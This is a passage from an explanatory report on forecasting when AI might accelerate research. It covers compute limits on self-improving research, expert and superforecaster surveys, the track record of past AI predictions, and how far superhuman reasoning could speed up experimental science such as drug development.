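The doubling at Anthropic can't settle the matter either, because r describes how research progresses when AI does it and only better software speeds it up. At Anthropic, humans still run the research, and the company keeps adding staff and computing power. Progress can accelerate under those conditions even if it would slow down as soon as the company stopped growing.

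### Could a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips as well as labour. If a company gained a million excellent AI researchers but no more chips, it would soon have many experiments waiting for chips to run on.

Under Greenblatt's formula, software that made labour twice as productive would make research only 2^0.55, or about 1.5, times as fast if the supply of chips stayed fixed. Each doubling would then take less time than the last only if r were above 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8. An r of 1.2 would be enough to start an explosion if research needed only labour, but not if it also needed chips in these proportions. Making research ten times as fast on the same chips would require labour to become about 66 times as productive.

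The formula may set the threshold too high, because better software can also save computing power. If researchers learn to train a model with half the chips, they can run twice as many experiments of the same size. If software improvements helped experiments as much as they helped labour, the threshold would fall back to 1. Better judgement could also save chips, since a researcher who chooses experiments well needs to run fewer.

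It may also be too optimistic, because the formula always allows extra labour to make up for a shortage of chips, however much that takes. If some experiments can't be made smaller or replaced by thinking, the time they take would limit the speed of research, as in Amdahl's law, no matter how intelligent the AI is. No company has yet had labour 66 times as productive as it was before AI, so the formula is untested under those conditions, and choosing between these possibilities is mostly a matter of judgement.

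However, the supply of chips is growing. Kwa says computing power is tripling every year, which by itself would raise the total input to research about 1.6-fold a year. In his example, computing power grows eightfold in two years while researchers become 3.5 times as productive. Research would then go about five times as fast, even though AI's own contribution had only just reached a factor of 2. A company could keep up rapid progress without a self-sustaining loop for as long as it could keep buying chips.

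## What do expert surveys and forecasting panels say?

Surveys collect the views of hundreds or thousands of people, whereas models of AI-driven research depend heavily on the judgements of a small group. Most of the dates forecast in surveys are well after 2027, but the latest rounds all took place before the news of November 2026.

### Three ways to collect a date

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. Portfolio reports that for the latest round, in December 2024, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It excluded replies from people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580.

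Some respondents give the year by which they think a milestone has a given probability of being reached, and others give the probability that it will be reached by a given year. The headline date is the year in which the average of their probabilities reaches 50%. Suppose one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2042 and another gives 10%. The average is 50%, so 2042 becomes the group's date, although neither researcher thinks the chance is 50%.

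According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have hardly changed since 2016, so the rounds are fairly comparable. The forecast date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 round, about 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly survey since the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as an attempt to track what experts and the public believe about AI, and why. The experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The institute also surveys superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world events. It reports the median answer for each group.

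Because many of the same people answer each time, the institute can see that their views change little. In spring 2026 it repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Nine months after first answering, 74% of the experts and superforecasters gave an answer within one level of their original one.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus enter a range of probable dates, which they can revise at any time. The site combines their forecasts and scores them once the answer is known. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. By 26 July, Metaculus listed October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one.

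| Group | When they answered | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, for non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Its superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
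| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

None of these dates is for superhuman scientific ability. The institute's AGI would have to do the non-physical part of a scientist's job better than 90% of professionals, which is a lower standard than beating the best researchers. Machines that can do every task would exceed the institute's standard because they could also do laboratory work.

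The institute's experts expect AGI eight years later than the researchers expect their milestone, even though the institute's AGI is easier to reach because it doesn't have to do physical work or be cheaper than people. The experts also answered more than a year after the researchers did, when AI was far more capable. Definitions can't explain this gap, so it probably comes from who answered and how the organisers asked the question.

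The experts' range is wide too. If AGI arrives before 2100, they give it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century, the typical expert's forecast implies about a 20% chance of AGI within 13 years, which a reader who looks only at the median will miss.

### How wording moves the answer

The largest known effect of wording comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. In 2023 the researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, a gap of 69 years. In the next round both dates were earlier and the gap shrank to 56 years.

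The gap is much smaller, only ten years, for the dates given a 10% chance. The researchers' answers in 2023 implied a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and a 10% chance of machines being able to take over every occupation by 2037. The answers are more consistent on how soon these machines might arrive than on when they probably will.

Sarma and colleagues say that framing can shift the forecast date for the same milestone by 10 to 15 years. But researchers don't change their answers with every change of wording. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about human extinction or similarly bad outcomes in four ways, and according to its *FAQ* the median was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. Careless answering is therefore unlikely to be the only reason that dates shift with framing.

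Under a looser definition, some researchers say AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

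In the same poll, 26% of respondents thought AI was already capable of recursive self-improvement. Some of them may have been thinking of AI that merely helps people build better AI. The poll had so few respondents and used such broad terms that it is weak evidence about when AI will do research on its own.

### Would AI researchers triple the pace of progress?

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on what would happen if AI could do AI research well. They asked 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 superforecasters. The main question was how likely it was that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts both computing power and better algorithms.

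This standard is demanding because growth compounds. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year for six years, it would have grown a millionfold. Matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year.

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought computing power was unlikely to accelerate sharply, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up.

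METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, moving to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' median rose to 18%. So the two groups probably disagreed more about whether such an AI would exist in time than about how it would affect the pace of progress.

A rough calculation supports this. Let P be the chance that AI passes the month-long test, and q the chance of a threefold acceleration if it doesn't. A consistent superforecaster with the median answers would have:

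8% = P × 18% + (1 − P) × q

Since q can't be negative, P can't be more than about 44%. The experts' nearly identical figures are consistent with a much higher P, but also with a belief that the test reveals little. Medians from such small groups may not fit this formula exactly, so the 44% limit is only approximate.

Both the experts and the superforecasters in the pilot thought it would mean little if AI beat humans at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many of them already expected that by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

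The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were divided on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme outcomes.

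METR calls the results only suggestive. Some participants seem to have understood the question differently, and on several questions their answers differed by factors of hundreds or more. The pilot is more useful than a date for AGI for forecasting research ability, because it separates whether AI can do research from what happens next. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but this doesn't settle the question because the increase is less than threefold and the finding covers one company for about a year.

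### Why the groups disagree

The people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. When AI Impacts published the 2023 results, a commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey, and would probably have answered differently. If those researchers also expect slower progress, the survey's dates are too early. The response rate was 15% in that round and lower in the latest one.

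The sample may also be biased in the opposite direction. Leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences whose authors AI Impacts surveys, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement was possible, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers see unreleased models and know how much they use AI in their own work. They may also have joined these companies because they already expected rapid progress. The interviews can't show how much of the difference comes from better information.

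Superforecasters typically start from how often something similar has happened before, while AI experts are more likely to start from what the newest models can do. Few technologies have tripled their pace of progress in a couple of years, so this difference may explain why the superforecasters gave a lower figure in the pilot. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than the experts had.

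But superforecasters are now less cautious than experts on some questions. In spring 2026 they expected AGI three years earlier than the institute's experts did. They also expected an AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks in 2028, while the experts expected this in 2030. Their estimates of AI's importance had risen about twice as much as the experts' since the previous summer.

Even 2028 implies a slowdown. The best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so the horizon needed to double about 2.4 times to reach eight hours. That would take until August 2027 at METR's long-run rate of progress, or until late November 2026 at the faster rate since 2024. The experts' median forecast therefore departs from both trends, though they may have had good reasons to expect slower progress.

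One of the survey's forecasts was also nearly reached before the survey closed. The experts' median forecast for the best model's 80% horizon at the end of the year was 3 hours 24 minutes. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam gives a higher figure of 4 hours for that model.

The AI Impacts survey has a much longer lag, as it was published 21 months after the researchers answered it. Over roughly the same period, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured rose from about an hour to at least 16 hours. The 2042 date is therefore good evidence of what published researchers thought at the end of 2024, but poor evidence of their current views. Views have probably shifted since November as well. Mother Jones reports that some observers who had doubted the more alarming forecasts have partly changed their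 minds.

Sarma and colleagues consider surveys useful for showing the spread of opinion in a field and how it changes after major events. They are much less confident in the dates, because AI researchers have no track record of predicting AGI. They also cite an analysis which found that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they are asked. The latest AI Impacts date, 18 years away, and the institute's, 24 years away, both fit this pattern. However, the 2016 date was 45 years away, and Metaculus's median fell from 50 years away to about 7, which wouldn't have happened if forecasters always placed AGI the same number of years away.

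They rate forecasting platforms higher for speed and for calibration on well-defined, short-term questions, but that calibration may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away. Platforms also need checkable criteria, which usually make the target narrower and easier to reach, so their forecast dates are probably too early for broader definitions of AGI.

Sarma and colleagues think the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction platforms and computing-based models strengthens the case that AGI is closer than people used to think. This is reasonable, but it relies on the methods being more independent than they are. Researchers, superforecasters and Metaculus users all watch the same models improve and read one another's forecasts, so they may agree because they have all drawn the same wrong lesson from recent progress.

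Experts also disagree widely about AI's scientific ability. In a 2025 round of the institute's panel, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. The median forecast would describe the middle of the group, but that is no reason to think it is right.

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several possible dates and to choose in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. One trigger they suggest is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. Todd estimates that the best available models can complete projects lasting about one working week.

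## How accurate have past forecasts of AI research ability been?

Few forecasts of superhuman research ability have reached their target dates, so most of the track record comes from old predictions of human-level AI and recent predictions about narrower goals. The famous old predictions gave dates that were too early, but in the last five years most forecasting panels have expected progress in mathematics and on benchmarks to come later than it did.

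### Simon and Newell's ten years

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem and become world chess champion. Simon had read the paper to operations researchers in November 1957.

By 1968, computers had neither proved an important new theorem nor beaten the world chess champion. The closest they came to a new theorem was in 1966, when a program called SAM helped its users prove a minor result in algebra. No program settled a well-known open problem by itself until 1996, when William McCune's EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, also in algebra. According to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, the best chess programs of 1968 were well below master level, and a computer didn't beat the world champion until 1997.

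Simon and Newell had some evidence for their optimism. Their program, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. It searched for proofs using heuristics, or rules of thumb about which steps to try. But these theorems were already known and had short proofs, and the search grows very quickly with the length of the proof. If there are ten options at each step, a five-step proof means searching up to 100,000 sequences, and a 20-step proof up to 10²⁰. A heuristic that cuts the options from ten to three reduces the 20-step search to about 3.5 billion sequences, but a 100-step search would still involve more than 10⁴⁷. Success on short proofs was therefore weak evidence that the program could find long ones, and faster computers alone couldn't make such long searches feasible.

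Some people were sceptical at the time. A chess expert quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* laughed when he read about the chess program behind the prediction, because he knew too much about chess. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, mocked the predictions in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, advising would-be prophets to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions.

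### A larger sample, and a mistake in it

Simon and Newell's forecast may not be typical, since people remember it partly because it failed so badly. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction gave a range and the year with a 50% chance if it gave probabilities. If someone predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unadjusted.

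The predictions Armstrong and Sotala examined often differed by 50 years or more on when AI would arrive. About a third of the predictions labelled as expert put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the others. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI's arrival. They also found little support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

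The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the database never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala apparently misread a column that recorded how each prediction was made, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, among others, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala both accept the correction.

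Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's actual occupation. Of the predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group put AI more than 75 years away. The sparse data suggest that predictions do vary with occupation, but they don't show which group is more accurate.

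The database also gives too much weight to people who published bold predictions. In the 1970s Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the whole survey as one prediction. The field as a whole may have been much more cautious than its famous members.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, which is progress that needs only work and money, from progress that needs a new idea. People can often predict grind fairly well. Armstrong and Sotala chose the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict. Forecasters did fail to anticipate the proof. In Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

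### Forecasts that were too low

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. They stopped on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 of the 172 questions. Four of these were about what AI would be able to do.

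| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

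AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. This was a clear test of mathematical reasoning on a known date, though not of research ability, since the olympiad is for secondary-school students.

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the outcomes weren't independent, because better language models helped with all of them. If they always happened together or not at all, the chance could be as high as 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters therefore still look too pessimistic, though the experts may have been unlucky.

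Other contests make bad luck a less convincing explanation. From 2021 to 2023, Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from several groups. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. Armstrong and Sotala had argued that experts need quick feedback to develop good judgement. People who forecast benchmark scores get it within about a year, and the machine-learning researchers seem to have learned from it.

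The institute's newer panel has made a similar error. On the hard programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, a model reached the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030 about four years early.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

The same panel also answered a question much closer to research. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, 14 months later.

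AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before the deadline, so this looks like another forecast that was far too low. However, the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, and the institute's two-year waiting period prevents it from accepting the proof before the end of 2028. The answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no, in which case a forecast of 0% for that date will get a perfect score.

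The answer for 2030 is also uncertain. The Clay Mathematics Institute took more than seven years to award the prize for the only earlier solution, and with a similar delay, the next award would come after 2030. Five specialists would also have to agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel, noticed the two-year rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He thought the rule might explain why other people's forecasts for 2030 were so low.

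The written explanations suggest that the rule was only part of the reason for the low forecasts. Many panelists with low forecasts cited it, but others said that current AI could not do the creative mathematics required, or that it would need an entirely new architecture. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against the claim about architecture, but weaker evidence against the claim about creativity, since Alpöge supplied the general approach.

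People who knew the field well also made this mistake. One panelist quoted Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious to these problems. By December 2026, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, Bridson expected that breakthroughs researchers had thought were decades away would come much sooner. The chess expert was right to trust his knowledge of chess in 1957, but similar confidence about mathematics misled people in 2025, so expertise in a subject isn't a reliable guide to when AI will master it.

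### The short-timeline forecasters

Forecasters who expected rapid progress deserve the same scrutiny. Daniel Kokotajlo's best-known early forecast is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an August 2021 blog post that describes each year up to 2026. The *AI 2027* team credits it with predicting chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps, as well as US controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. These are impressive predictions for a post written more than a year before ChatGPT, though Kokotajlo is on the team that selected them.

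He predicted at least one capability too late. In the post, AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already among the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. His social predictions were less successful. He expected propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into a few separate ideological territories by 2026, which hasn't happened on anything like that scale. The post is a story without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it, and readers who liked it will probably remember its correct predictions better than its wrong ones.

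*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains more numbers. The scenario, published in April 2025, reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that progress in 2025 was 65% as fast as in the scenario, then revised that to 75%. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029, and at 75%, around the end of 2028.

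The short-timeline forecasters graded themselves and decided how to combine very different measures into one percentage, so an independent grader might have got a different result. To their credit, they published an unfavourable one. The test was also short, so falling 35% behind over the rest of 2025 amounts to a delay of only about three months, compared with about four years for the panel's error on LiveCodeBench Pro. On measured capabilities, these forecasters have so far been closer than the experts, although they erred in the opposite direction.

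### What companies claimed

AI companies' claims about current ability can mislead forecasters too. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site only meant that Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in published papers.

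Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it isn't evidence that AI can prove new theorems. Anyone who moved their forecast earlier because of the announcement should have moved it back. Concluding that AI was far from solving such problems would have been just as wrong, since OpenAI released its hundreds of solutions to open problems within a year.

In October 2025 OpenAI also set itself a target of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and it declared the target met that September. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. OpenAI wrote the definition, made the measurements and judged the result. In October its agents still needed help with most tasks of four to eight hours. That can be consistent with the definition, because human interns need help too, but whether the target was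 met depends on how much help is allowed. The forecast was roughly right about the direction and speed of progress, but it's weak support for OpenAI's next target, an AI researcher by March 2028, because that system would have to manage with far less help.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did better than many of the experts who dismissed statements like his. In January 2025 he said that his company was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 a Navier–Stokes result it had produced using 10,000 AI agents. If that result holds up, Hassabis was off by about two months and wrong about which company would do it. Mayland had treated Hassabis's statement as the most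 important evidence for his own forecast.

### Benchmarks and the wider world

Forecasts have often overestimated AI's effects outside the laboratory. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In 2019 Elon Musk wrongly expected a million Tesla robotaxis to be on the road in 2020.

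The tournament's forecasts about other technologies showed a similar pattern. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected companies to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

The difference may arise because a company can raise a benchmark score by training a better model, but a new technology changes the world only when other people build things, pay for them and get permission to use them. Mayland made this point about self-driving cars, which need approval city by city. He predicted that they would provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert said 7.3%.

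The evidence for this pattern is suggestive but patchy. Hinton's and Musk's predictions are well known because they were wrong, and nobody has counted the dull predictions about AI's effects that came true. The hydrogen and carbon-capture forecasts aren't about AI. The pattern also has exceptions. For example, AI companies' revenue grew fast enough in 2026 to help move the AI Futures Project's forecast dates earlier.

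The record also depends on when forecasts are checked. A forecast of 2035 is shown to be too late if the event happens sooner, but it can't be shown to be too early until 2035. Human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2012, so every failed prediction in Armstrong and Sotala's database had given too early a date. The long-range forecasts that have already failed in 2026 are those that gave too late a date. Bellman's joke about negative predictions rests on this asymmetry. It doesn't explain the tournament's errors on benchmarks, because those questions had fixed dates and forecasters could have erred in either direction.

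Some forecasts come from very few people. Metaculus' question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035 in June 2026, but only 17 people had answered it. It also requires the AI to work independently and the solution to appear in a peer-reviewed paper, so the Riemann proof wouldn't count. In larger projects, many questions go without a clear answer. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that 69 of 111 questions commissioned in 2019 had clear answers by June 2023.

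### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

The tournament's results give little reason to trust forecasters more about 2040 because they predicted AI benchmark results well. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on long-term risks. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate overall, so the superforecasters' larger errors on AI didn't reflect a general lack of skill.

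Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The result supports extending AI trends over a year or two, but it is much weaker evidence about a change with no precedent, such as AI taking over AI research.

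Long-range forecasts can also depend on the exact question. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would say by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey shortly after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. More superforecasters answered the second question, and it defined AGI more demandingly, as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy just as deeply.

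The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom has said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. If he has, the experts will again have been more accurate, but only five of them answered the question.

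## Would superhuman reasoning make experimental science faster?

Superhuman reasoning would almost certainly speed up experimental science, but probably by much less than mathematics, because even well-planned experiments take time. The difference depends on whether AI only shortens the thinking between experiments or also lets scientists run fewer, better ones.

### Why a drug takes longer to check than a proof

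The Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. Nobody can check a cancer drug that quickly, because finding out whether it works means giving it to patients and waiting. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that each test in biomedicine is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. AI therefore can't simply generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that pass, as it can in mathematics.

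The results are also noisy, since some patients recover without treatment and others get worse despite it. Trial planners commonly estimate that each group needs about 16 / d² patients, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while a strong one with a d of 0.8 needs about 25.

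Laboratory skill is another obstacle. King thinks humans still have better hands-on know-how than AI, and a written method rarely includes everything an experienced technician does. An AI system that has read every paper on growing cells may still fail to identify why the cells in a particular batch keep dying.

### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known forecast for experimental science is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He describes a "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and direct laboratory equipment or human staff through a computer. He imagines millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts that such AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

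Amodei doesn't think intelligence alone would be enough. Economists ask how much one more worker adds when everything else stays the same, and he asks the same about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent AI in the same way:

- **Speed of the outside world:** cells grow at their own rate, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones finish.
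- **Need for data:** particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity:** nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- **Human constraints:** laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials slow things down.
- **Physical laws:** nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

He still expects a tenfold speed-up because he thinks better researchers could make major discoveries ten times as often. He estimates that biology has about one a year, often a new tool such as genome sequencing, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the projects were also small, so a lack of money probably wasn't the main obstacle.

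Amodei also argues that scientists could have made many of these discoveries years earlier. His example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which comes from a bacterial immune system. Researchers noticed this system's unusual DNA in 1987 but took another 25 years to use it for editing genes. The example is weaker than it looks, because nobody showed by experiment that bacteria use the system against viruses until 2007. Smarter biologists might have thought of that experiment sooner, but they would still have had to run it.

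Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though both would be at least a hundredfold speed-up. Some experiments have to follow one another, and each takes a minimum amount of time, so very few rounds of animal experiments fit in one year. Several rounds fit in ten years, and AI could run many projects in parallel in each.

Some commenters on a LessWrong post of Amodei's essay found this too cautious and asked why AI would stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for a decade. One argued that humanlike robots could make experiments at least ten times faster than if AI worked through people. In a footnote, Amodei says AI will probably build better AI, but that other limits will reduce the benefit. A commenter replied that nobody can be sure these limits are unavoidable, given how much thought AI could devote to getting around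 them. That is a fair reason to be uncertain about Amodei's figure, but it doesn't support any particular higher one.

In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he keeps the same definition and says it could be one or two years away or considerably further off. Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential* describes him as expecting it within a few years. Nobody has yet shown that an AI system meets the whole definition, and the 5 to 10 years in his forecast for biology start only when one does. If that happened in 2027, the forecast would come due between 2032 and 2037. Parts of it would be hard to check even then. Amodei points out that if AI doubled the human lifespan, people might not know it by then.

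### A ten-year drug programme

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with two years of analysis and design and eight years of laboratory work and trials. If AI does the analysis and design 100 times faster, those two years shrink to about a week. The programme still takes just over eight years, so it is only about 1.25 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts this kind of arithmetic but argues that better thinking can replace some of the testing. A clever enough scientist may notice that old data already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. AI could also run many tests at once and interpret the tangled results.

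The website's example is the Human Genome Project, which was supposed to take 15 years. Better methods and equipment helped it finish two years early, with most of the mapping done in the last two years. Despite this fast final stage, the whole project took only 13% less time than planned.

Better reasoning could also reduce the number of drugs that fail. Suppose a company always has 100 drug programmes running, and one in ten leads to an approved drug. For simplicity, assume that failed programmes take as long as successful ones.

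| What AI changes | Years per programme | Success rate | Approved drugs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Analysis and design are 100 times faster | 8 | 10% | 1.25 |
| The company also chooses better candidates | 8 | 20% | 2.5 |
| Testing also takes half as long | 4 | 20% | 5 |
| The company chooses much better candidates | 4 | 50% | 12.4 |

The company gets about 12 times as many drugs, and most of the gain comes from choosing better candidates. With 1,000 programmes instead of 100, it would get about 124 drugs a year, but each would still take four years. It would also need ten times the laboratory space and trial volunteers, which better reasoning can't supply.

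Amodei gives a reason to think testing could take half as long. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The formula for trial size supports this argument, since a drug with four times the effect needs a sixteenth as many patients. He also points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

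But trials also have to look for harm. If a side effect affects one person in 1,000, about 3,000 people must take the drug for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, however well the drug works. Some diseases develop so slowly that a benefit takes years to appear. Amodei hopes that AI will create animal models, cell models or simulations that predict human results more accurately, so that companies need fewer rounds of trials. However, researchers would first have to check those predictions against results from patients.

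### How much evidence does a superhuman mind need?

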